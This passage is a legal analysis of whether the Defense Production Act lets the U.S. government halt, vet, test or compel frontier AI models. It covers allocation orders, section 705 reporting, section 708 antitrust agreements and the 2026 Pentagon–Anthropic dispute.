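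The government's most natural argument for calling hosting a service depends on there being a critical technology item, which must be a material. If the model is that item, the government has conceded that the model is a material and that cutting off the service everywhere would control the model's distribution.

The government could get around this by naming the chips as the material, since the order wouldn't restrict who can buy chips. It could also call the model a "process", which the definition of industrial resources lists separately from materials, or rely on the definition of services, which isn't exhaustive.

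Presidents haven't used this gap between materials and services to avoid making findings. Obama's 2012 delegation order and Trump's March 2020 order on medical resources both treated control of materials in the civilian market as "including applicable services". Another president could drop those words, but for now a company can cite them to argue that the findings are necessary.

The parties would also disagree about what counts as "general distribution". If the relevant material is AI models as a class, an order removing one of many might not control general distribution. If the material is the named model, the order would end its distribution completely, because the developer is the only source.

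The limit applies more clearly to published weights. A downloadable file looks much more like a product than a hosted service does, so the government would probably have to make the findings and call the file scarce, even though anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.

Section 4511(b) protects a hosted model less than the summaries suggest. The government's argument that the limit doesn't cover services is slightly stronger than the argument that it does. The narrow reading therefore depends heavily on what it means to "allocate" a service.

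### An order to withdraw a model within 24 hours

Suppose Commerce orders a company to withdraw a hosted model, Model X, within 24 hours. Attackers are using the model to find flaws in hospital and bank software. Assume the government is right about the facts.

The government first needs a national defense purpose. It would argue that hospitals and banks are critical infrastructure, that protecting critical infrastructure is part of national defense, and that taking a tool away from attackers protects that infrastructure. The stated purpose is sound, since the Commerce rules already include critical infrastructure protection among the activities approved for support under the Act. Homeland Security would still have to approve the particular program, but the order would probably meet the national defense requirement.

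However, the Act doesn't authorize an order just because the order serves national defense. National defense also includes emergency preparedness, which the Commerce rules define to cover evacuating civilians and controlling traffic, panic and the use of lighting. If a qualifying purpose were enough, Commerce could order a city to evacuate under the Act. The more natural reading is that Commerce can get the buses and fuel for an evacuation that someone else has the authority to order. In the same way, it can get repair tools, engineers' services and computing time for the hospitals. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the definition alone, but a defender of the order will also rely on the word "allocate".

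The order fails under the priorities power because it doesn't require the company to supply anything. The 24-hour deadline is not the obstacle, since the company might have as little as six hours to accept or reject an order for emergency preparedness.

An agency might try ordering a safer version of Model X, retrained not to look for software flaws, since that would at least be a product. The company could refuse, saying that it doesn't supply such a version, and Commerce could override the refusal. They would then dispute whether the Act can make companies create new products. But even if the government won, it would receive the safer version while the public went on using the original.

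Under the allocation power, Commerce would issue a directive requiring the company to stop offering Model X. The department's allocation rules require a supply problem and a written plan, so it would first have to identify a shortage or change the rules. The Act sets no minimum notice for such an order, but 24 hours would be very fast by recent standards. The restrictions that followed the July 2026 minerals finding took effect 28 days later.

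If a court classifies Model X as a material and the order controls its general distribution, the president must find that the model is scarce. That finding would be hard to support if anyone with a subscription can use the model, unless computing capacity is running short. He must also find a defense requirement for Model X that he can't otherwise meet without disrupting the civilian market, but the government doesn't want to use the model. On these facts the order should fail, unless the court accepts the president's findings without examining the basis for them.

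If Model X is a service outside section 4511(b), the president doesn't need either finding, and the case depends on the meaning of "allocate". The Commerce rules define allocation as control of the distribution of materials, services or facilities for a defense purpose. The government would argue that stopping distribution is one way of controlling it. The company would reply that allocation requires at least one recipient, so a manager who closes the office parking lot hasn't allocated the spaces. The company has the better argument on ordinary meaning, but the wartime closures and the present rule on directives give the government enough support to make the outcome uncertain.

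The order's chances improve if Model X stays available to defenders such as hospitals and banks, because the order then has recipients and is recognizably an allocation. Whether Model X is a material or a service could then decide the case. If it is a service, the president may not need to find scarcity. If it is a material, he must show that the defenders can't get enough of it while the public has access, and rated orders that put the defenders first would usually solve that problem.

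The rest of the Act would do little to help the government take Model X offline. The company could decline any money offered under Title III. Under Title VII the government could subpoena test results and usage records, which might show how serious the attacks were, but Model X would stay online in the meantime. The express power to block foreign takeovers applies only if there is a foreign buyer.

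### What the rest of the statute suggests

Commerce used the allocation power to forbid certain sales in August 2026, so the narrow reading has to accept that the Act allows some prohibitions. The order covers tungsten scrap and black mass, the material left when recyclers shred lithium-ion batteries. From August 27, American sellers had to sell only to U.S. persons and keep the material in the country for a year unless Commerce authorized otherwise, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) called the order Commerce's first allocation order restricting exports. Because of the order, the observation that presidents hardly use the allocation power is also somewhat out of date.

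Even so, the order is about supply, since it keeps the scrap from foreign buyers so that American ones can have it. Commerce said the rule was necessary to "immediately secure the supply" of the minerals (quoted in Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2026, *Commerce Publishes Temporary Final Rule Restricting Export of "Black Mass"*).

Commerce may excuse a company from its minerals rule if compliance would be contrary to the Act's intent, for instance by reducing the total domestic supply, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It may also let a company send scrap abroad for processing if the processed material comes back. A halt order would reduce the domestic supply of a model to zero, which would be a reason for an exception by the standard Commerce applied to scrap. This is one temporary rule about minerals, and Commerce might say that danger calls for a different standard,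 but the rule is the department's most recent account of what an allocation order is meant to achieve.

Congress described the Act's purpose in similar terms. The declaration of policy in the U.S. Code begins with a finding that national security depends on the ability of domestic industry "to supply materials and services for the national defense". It mentions protecting critical infrastructure, but as one of several actions needed to keep the industrial base healthy. Ball and Frazier quote Ashley Mehra, who wrote that the original purpose was to let the government "compel private industry to produce strategically necessary resources". A court would probably give this purpose some weight, but a statement of purpose can't override a power that Congress granted in plain words.

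The Act also contains a few express restrictions. One section restricts hoarding of scarce materials the president has designated, and another prohibits companies controlled by foreign governments from buying certain American defense contractors. Congress evidently knew how to write a prohibition into the Act when it wanted one, but the Act has no section on recalls, product safety or licences to sell.

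Other statutes that expressly grant recall powers address matters such as how dangerous a product must be, whether the maker gets a hearing, whom it must notify and who bears the cost. The Act has no such rules, which suggests that Congress wasn't thinking about recalls. This inference has limits, though, because the Act doesn't mention export bans on masks or battery scrap either, and the government has imposed both under the general word "allocate".

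### Baker's call for clear words

In a related argument, James Baker, the former military appeals judge, says the Act's text doesn't support FEMA and Homeland Security's view that companies must accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Baker writes that if Congress had wanted to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

The Act's text is less favorable to Baker than this suggests. It lets the president require performance by "any person he finds to be capable" of it, and a company can be capable of making a product it has never sold. But Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse an order for such a product by default, which suggests the department did not think the Act clearly required acceptance.

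Baker's argument applies only partly to a halt order. A halt is easier to comply with, because any company can stop providing a service, while making an unfamiliar product may take new staff and equipment. But a halt is further from the words of the statute. The agencies Baker disagrees with can point to the phrase "acceptance and performance", but a company told to shut down a model has no contract to accept or perform. If Congress must clearly authorize the government to make a company produce something new, it is difficult to see why vaguer words should be enough to make it withdraw its main product.

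Rozenshtein similarly thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they find a power of vast economic or political weight. But he and Baker were both writing about compelled supply, not about an order to take a model off the market.

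## The view that the Act supports reporting and testing but not approval before release

Arguments about halting a model mostly concern Title I. Someone who doubts that Title I allows this can still think the Act lets the government find out what a model can do, because Title VII contains a broad power to demand information. On this view, a company may have to answer officials' questions about a model, and perhaps let them test it, but it can then release the model without their permission.

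### The power to demand information

The president's power to gather information comes from section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The section lets the president obtain information and reports from any person, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Any use of the power must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, but the president has discretion to decide whether it is. In 2003 Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of American industry's ability to support the national defense.

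Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and check that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose the information it provides unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. By its terms, the power continues for two years after the Act expires. If Congress let the Act lapse, the government could presumably keep sending questionnaires after losing the power to issue rated orders, although it would have less reason to do so because less of the Act would be left to administer.

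The Commerce Department uses section 705 to survey industries, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules at 15 CFR Part 702. A company that receives a survey must answer it completely and on time, even if it has a nondisclosure agreement with a customer. Commerce may exempt some companies, including those less than a year old and those with no physical presence in the United States. If a company doesn't answer, Commerce can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Defying the court's order is contempt. Willfully refusing to answer is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. The $10,000 fine is small for a frontier developer, so the prospect of contempt or prison is probably a stronger reason to comply.

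### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, applied this power to AI. It directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order's definition, which Commerce repeated in the Federal Register (2024), covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report.

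In practice the duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and capacity. A cluster of that size would reach the main training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum throughout. At 40 percent of the maximum it would take about 29 days.

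Each developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held the weights, and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done in response. Commerce was particularly interested in whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Section 4.2 required developers to report test results, not to run the tests, though people often describe it as a testing requirement.

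Commerce started with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. On September 11 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to notify it each quarter of any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any follow-up. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated the extra work at 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies.

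President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The rule would have become section 702.7 of Commerce's survey regulations, but Counsel Stack's *15 CFR Part 702* lists only sections 702.1 to 702.6, none of them about AI. There is no record of the government blocking or delaying a model under section 4.2, and neither the reporting duty nor the proposed rule gave officials a way to do so.

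### Whether reporting was already an overreach

Commerce defended the rule as ordinary information gathering about an industry that defense depends on. It argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model. Most of this reasoning is about supply. Commerce wanted to ensure that the models "are available to the defense industrial base", and that aim would not easily justify keeping a model off the market. But Commerce also wanted to know whether foreign adversaries or terrorists could misuse the models, which is closer to safety regulation.

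The main scholarly criticism came from Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra concedes that Biden "plausibly derived" the disclosure duty from section 705, but objects that the section covers only information needed to administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that goods and services critical to defense are available. She argues that AI was "not in short supply" and that the order addressed fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content, which have little to do with defense production. She also thinks a court might apply the major questions doctrine, because compliance could be expensive and delay products.

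The argument about purpose has some force, but it applies more to the order as a whole than to section 4.2. The passages on fraud and labeling come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, and section 4.2 did not require companies to report on either. The argument about cost is weak because Mehra gives no figure, and 5,000 hours a year is very little for companies that can afford training runs of this size.

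Mehra also thinks an order could stand if it addressed specific foreign threats and had a concrete connection to defense. One of her examples is an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. That would be more intrusive than section 4.2, which set no requirements for how models are trained, and it is not obvious which provision of the Act would support it.

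The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, objected more broadly. NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the AI provisions "clearly an overreach" and a "backdoor licensing regime". NTU argued that AI had little provable connection to national defense and that the hacking and biological weapons threats raised in the order might not be feasible. It wanted Congress to narrow the Act's uses and to approve new interpretations of it.

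Events have since undercut NTU's factual argument. By May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The charge that section 4.2 created a licensing system was also wrong, because no company needed Commerce's approval to release a model. The charge is more reasonable as a worry about what reporting might lead to, because a government that receives test results every quarter will sometimes see one it doesn't like and will then look for a power to act on it.

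### Why a duty to report is not a duty to wait

Suppose Commerce had adopted its rule, and a company gave notice on April 15 of a training run planned for May 1. Commerce sends its questions on April 25, so the answers are due on May 25, and the company can start training on May 1 without having answered any of them. In August, its tests show that the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and the company reports this accurately when asked. Refusing to answer would have broken the law, but once the company has answered, the rule requires nothing more, and it can release the model the same day.

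Section 705 also authorizes the government only to gather information, and its penalties are for withholding information or obstructing an inquiry. A rule against releasing a model before officials approve it would instead regulate what the company does with its product.

The government could try to use a reporting deadline to delay releases. Section 705 lets the president require reports "by regulation", so Commerce might order companies to file their test results 30 days before any release. Commerce could defend the deadline as time to read the reports, and a short delay has a better chance in court than an approval requirement. It would still be vulnerable, because section 705 contains neither a waiting period nor a power to block. By contrast, Congress wrote a waiting period into the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 when it wanted companies to report large mergers and then wait before completing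 them. The Defense Production Act's own provision on foreign takeovers also expressly lets the president block a deal as well as investigate it. Even if a court upheld the deadline, a company could release its model after the 30 days whatever the report contained.

If officials learned something alarming from a report, they could turn to the allocation power in Title I, but they would face all the difficulties of using that power to halt a model. The report would give them evidence of danger, but the main difficulty is whether Title I authorizes them to order a halt.

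### The case against compulsory vetting

Ball and Frazier wrote in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to new models. They considered three laws and quickly dismissed two, IEEPA (the emergency economic powers law) and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched readings required. They took the third, the Defense Production Act, more seriously but called it "an unlikely stable legal basis".

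They argue that Title I's defense contracts and Title III's financial incentives are not natural ways to inspect a product before its release. That leaves Title VII, which they describe as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the Act. They think Title VII's information power has a marginal role, letting officials examine a company's books, records and property to find weak points in the supply chains that matter in a war. A general-purpose AI model may have little direct connection to any particular defense program or industrial shortage, so the president would be "hard pressed to find a clear hook" for compulsory vetting. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

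Ball and Frazier's argument is persuasive about approval before release, since nothing in Title VII mentions it, but it is less complete as an account of the Act. They describe Title I only as a power over contracts and do not discuss the allocation power, which a defender of compulsory vetting would cite first. FEMA used that power in its 2020 rule on masks to require official approval before each export. They also describe the information power as marginal, which is a judgment about its usual role, and the text of section 705 is broader than that description suggests.

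They propose a voluntary "kick the tires" period instead. A developer whose model has materially new abilities would give it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, two or three weeks before general release. If the center found that the model threatened critical infrastructure or government networks, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps organizations defend their computers. CISA's director could then use an existing federal fund to help state governments, companies and others look for weaknesses and repair them. They argue that developers would cooperate because none wants to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, and because cooperation makes a compulsory system less likely.

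Under the proposal, the government would use the time to prepare potential victims, so it wouldn't need to stop the release. But two or three weeks is little time to repair the software of a hospital system or a county election office. The proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the director can use the fund only if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably count as a significant incident. But the incident is harder to call specific when nobody knows who will attack which targets.

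In May 2026 several companies agreed to share models with the center before release, although officials were "not blocking releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The voluntary federal framework that followed in June called for 30 days of access before release.

### Demanding the model itself

The Act is more likely to support compelled disclosure of a model than compulsory approval, though much depends on what officials ask for.

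| Demand | Closest wording in section 705 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests the company has already run | "reports" and "records" | Showing a link to the Act or to a study of industry |
| Results of new tests that officials specify | "reports" | The company has to run an experiment in order to have something to report |
| Access for officials to run their own tests | "inspection" of "property" | Running a model may go beyond inspecting it |
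| A copy of the weights | "information" | The government acquires the product itself |
| A promise not to release without approval | None | The demand isn't for information |

Commerce already asks companies for forecasts in its surveys, so companies sometimes have to produce new information to respond. Requiring new tests is therefore a smaller step than it may seem. A week of red-team testing costs far more than a sales forecast, but the statute doesn't distinguish between them.

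The closest question is whether the Act lets officials access a model to test it. Because the word "property" follows "books, records, and other writings, premises", a company could argue that it means physical things an inspector might look at on a visit, such as machines and stocks of parts. The government would reply that inspecting a machine often includes switching it on, and that the only way to inspect a model is to give it tasks and see what it does. If officials ran tests on the company's computers and took away only the results, a court could plausibly call that an inspection.

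The legal case for demanding a model's weights is weaker. Weights are literally information, and section 705 provides for the government to receive copies of a company's documents. But a copy of the weights would let the government run the model for any purpose, indefinitely and without paying. The demand therefore looks much more like requisition, a power Congress allowed to lapse in 1953, than a survey.

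Any of these demands must also serve the administration of the Act or a study of the industrial base. Testing whether a model can help defense suppliers find flaws in their software easily meets this requirement, but testing whether it is too dangerous for the public does not, even though the tests might be identical.

Voluntary testing creates another obstacle, because Commerce may not demand data that duplicates adequate and authoritative data it can get from a federal source. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce, has already examined a model with the developer's consent, the developer could cite those results to refuse a second examination. The government would then have to show that the voluntary tests had left something out.

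The procedure for enforcing subpoenas mentions only testimony and documents, so to enforce a demand for access, the government would probably rely on the criminal penalty or on a separate section that lets it ask a court to order compliance with the Act. It could probably compel some testing this way, particularly on the company's own computers and for a stated defense purpose. But if the company asked for confidentiality, the government might need the president's approval even to warn hospitals about what the tests had found.

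### Agreements among competitors

Voluntary agreements under section 708 of Title VII could also affect releases. They cannot force a company to do anything, but they carry an antitrust defense that could make it safer for several companies to hold back releases together.

Under the U.S. Code, the president or an official he has chosen must first find that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The official must normally consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to approach them. A government official chairs the meetings where the companies develop the agreement, and a full transcript is kept. The official in charge must then certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement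 could reasonably achieve its purpose. An approved agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it at any time.

A company that relies on the defense has to prove that it followed the rules and kept within the agreement, and that the government actively supervised what it did. It loses the defense if its purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. Section 708 also gives a company a defense against customers' breach-of-contract claims if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did during an emergency to carry out the agreement.

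Governments have generally used these agreements to increase or secure supply. The FTC describes their aim as "solving production and distribution problems". *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) covers the government's use of section 708 that year in its response to COVID-19. In April 2026, antitrust officials approved arrangements for an Energy Department consortium meant to keep fuel available for nuclear reactors, according to the Justice Department (2026).

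Before 2009, a section 708 agreement to pause AI development would probably not have qualified, because a pause reduces supply and agreements had to serve defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress replaced that wording in 2009, and an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense". Since national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, companies could argue that delaying the release of models that can break into power grids qualifies.

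### The September 2026 lawsuit and an agreed pause

Laboratories need such protection because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pause could count as an agreement to limit output. The risk is low if each laboratory decides for itself, but it rises as they add commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, the features that would make a pause work.

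Even if a court weighed benefits, it might not count safety among them. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called the defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. They claim that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would dictate harms consumers by making their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).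 The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to carry out the idea, since supporting it publicly does not necessarily amount to an agreement.

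Section 708 would not help the companies in this case. Its defense covers only agreements that the president initiated, and Amodei's essay was a private proposal. The president also could not protect the September statements by approving an agreement later, because the defense covers only steps taken within the official process.

The text of section 708 could cover a future agreement to delay certain models until they passed specified tests, if the president started the process and the companies followed it. The Attorney General could more easily make the required finding for a narrow agreement than for an open-ended halt to development. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a possible case in which companies want to give the government more than 30 days with an unreleased model but fear falling behind if they do so alone. An agreement that each would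 provide 90 days' access would be limited in time and have an obvious defense purpose. It would come close to vetting before release, but it would be voluntary and apply only to the companies that joined.

A broad pause would be harder to arrange. Anthropic has argued that a meaningful one would need laboratories in several countries to take part. A defense under American antitrust law does not protect them from European or Asian regulators. Companies would also have to discuss secret research plans at meetings that are open to interested outsiders unless the official in charge closes them.

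In late 2026 politics was a greater obstacle than any of these. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Section 708 can't work without the president and the Attorney General, so companies can't use it to get around an administration that opposes a pause.

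A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026 would protect companies that coordinate delays in good faith to address listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting, but they would not have to wait for the president to begin the process.

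## The view that the Act matters mainly as a threat

The Act's legal scope matters less if companies give in before a court rules. The day after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court" as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

Rozenshtein was drawing on James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who wrote in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) that the availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". In Baker's example, the Biden administration got most of what it wanted from vaccine manufacturers by consulting them and giving priority to contracts for the materials they needed, so it never had to use the allocation power. But those manufacturers wanted to make vaccines, and Baker called this a "friendly" use of the Act, so his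 example is weaker evidence about what happens when the government gives an unwilling company three days to agree.

### Why a doubtful power can still give leverage

A company that receives an order under Title I has to respond before any judge has ruled on it, and willful disobedience is a crime. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI therefore expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. A court can suspend an order within days, but the government might still get several days of compliance, even if the order is later struck down.

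An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of a halt could affect a company's decision. Officials ask a company to restrict a new model for two weeks, which would cost it $70 million, and threaten a 90-day halt if it refuses. A halt would cost $10 million a day. The company's lawyers think there is an 80 percent chance that a court would lift the order after a week and a 20 percent chance that it would stay in place for the full 90 days. If officials are certain to carry out the threat, refusing has an expected cost of $236 million (80 percent of $70 million for a one-week halt plus 20 percent of $900 million for a 90-day halt). The company should therefore accept the restriction, even though it would probably win in court.

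If the company thinks officials have only a one in four chance of issuing the order, the expected cost of refusing falls to $59 million, and the company should refuse. Officials' leverage therefore depends on both the law and how willing they seem to use it.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. This account comes from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought.

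On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum (2026) for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI services contract within 180 days (by July 8).

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defense systems. Or he might instead invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

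The Pentagon had a practical reason to want Claude, which was then the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a defense official said before the meeting, "we need them and we need them now".

Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He offered to help with the transition if the Pentagon preferred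 another supplier.

The government acted before its deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the supply chain designation.

### Whether the government invoked the Act

As far as the public record shows, the government never formally invoked the Act against Anthropic. The lawsuit in California challenged Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the formal designation that followed in March. None of these relied on the Act, and the designation cited a procurement statute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned the Act in its findings only as something Hegseth said he might use.

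Trump made a further threat, writing that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply, with civil and criminal consequences, unless it was helpful during the phase-out. He didn't name a statute. Title I would have been an obvious candidate, but Amodei had already offered to keep the models available for as long as necessary.

Hegseth also could not have carried out the whole threat alone. The Pentagon can place rated orders, but it would have needed Commerce to override a refusal by Anthropic or to issue an allocation order.

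The threat did not make Anthropic drop either restriction. The two sides kept negotiating, and on March 4 a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, so the ultimatum cannot explain their decision.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) report in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that Altman said the agreement preserved the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. They add that OpenAI relied on technical protections and its own staff in classified settings, whereas Anthropic had wanted contractual bans. If Altman's account is accurate, a company could still negotiate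 over the same two subjects after the Pentagon had made an example of Anthropic.

The threat later hurt the government in court. In August the California judge, ruling largely for Anthropic, treated Hegseth's suggestion to use the Act as evidence that officials didn't really think the company would sabotage its models. The ruling didn't settle the dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, because in September a federal appeals court upheld a designation under a different statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

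This is one case, and it became public partly because the company refused. When a company gives in privately, outsiders may never learn that officials mentioned the Act, so it is hard to know how often such threats succeed.

### The same model without contractual limits

Accounts of the February threat differ on what the government would have compelled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described it as a demand for Anthropic's services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) similarly reported that the Pentagon would use the software even if the company didn't agree. But a senior official told Axios that the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt the model itself, without any safeguards. The government's legal case is much stronger if it only wanted to change the contract.

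Under that version, the government would be asking for the same model on different terms, and the allocation power arguably lets it set those terms. It could instead place a rated order and have Commerce override Anthropic's objection to the terms.

The facts in the later lawsuit support this argument. The Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual, so removing the two restrictions would have required no engineering work. Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the military used the model.

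Anthropic's reply that the restrictions are part of the product is still reasonable. A company that rents out cranes but forbids customers to lift people with them offers a narrower service than a company with no such rule, even if the cranes are identical. Anthropic could add that the Pentagon had accepted these terms for two years.

A defense consultant told Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods and doesn't cover software customized for sensitive government work. That argument is weak, because the Pentagon routinely puts priority ratings on contracts for custom-built weapons.

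Bullock saw no clear winner on the contractual demand and Rozenshtein leaned slightly toward the government, but Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, expected the government to lose. In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Grantham-Philips quotes him as saying that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product the company considered unsafe. The lack of precedent is relevant but doesn't prove much, because presidents have rarely used the allocation power. On the Act's text alone, the government has a respectable case for changing the terms.

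### A retrained model

The government's position is much weaker if it wants Anthropic to retrain Claude. A developer cannot remove trained behavior by deleting a clause or switching off a filter. Lee and colleagues explain that safety training shapes how a model reasons and responds, so removing it would produce "a fundamentally different system". Anthropic can also point to evidence in the California case that engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and have to train a new model to replace it.

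A retrained Claude therefore looks like a new product, and it is disputed whether the Act can compel a company to make one. The government's best textual argument is that the definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this argument, partly because of the major questions doctrine. A company might also object on First Amendment grounds if training decisions count as expression.

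Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders that support their existing powers. In one of the cases, a New York magistrate judge refused the request, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Under the Defense Production Act, the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did, because Congress expressly granted a power to compel. It would still be unclear how much work the government could require under that power.

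A halt order does not require a company to supply any product, so neither the argument about terms nor the one about development would help the government defend it.

### Threatening a halt

In February the government wanted a model it considered essential. If it instead wanted to withdraw a model it considered dangerous, some parts of the threat of using the Act would be stronger and others weaker.

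The government would have more leverage if it no longer needed the product. Anthropic could hold out partly because the Pentagon depended on Claude and would have had to replace it. If the government wanted a hosted model offline, the developer would only have to shut off access, which takes no new engineering. The government could check compliance within minutes by trying to use the service.

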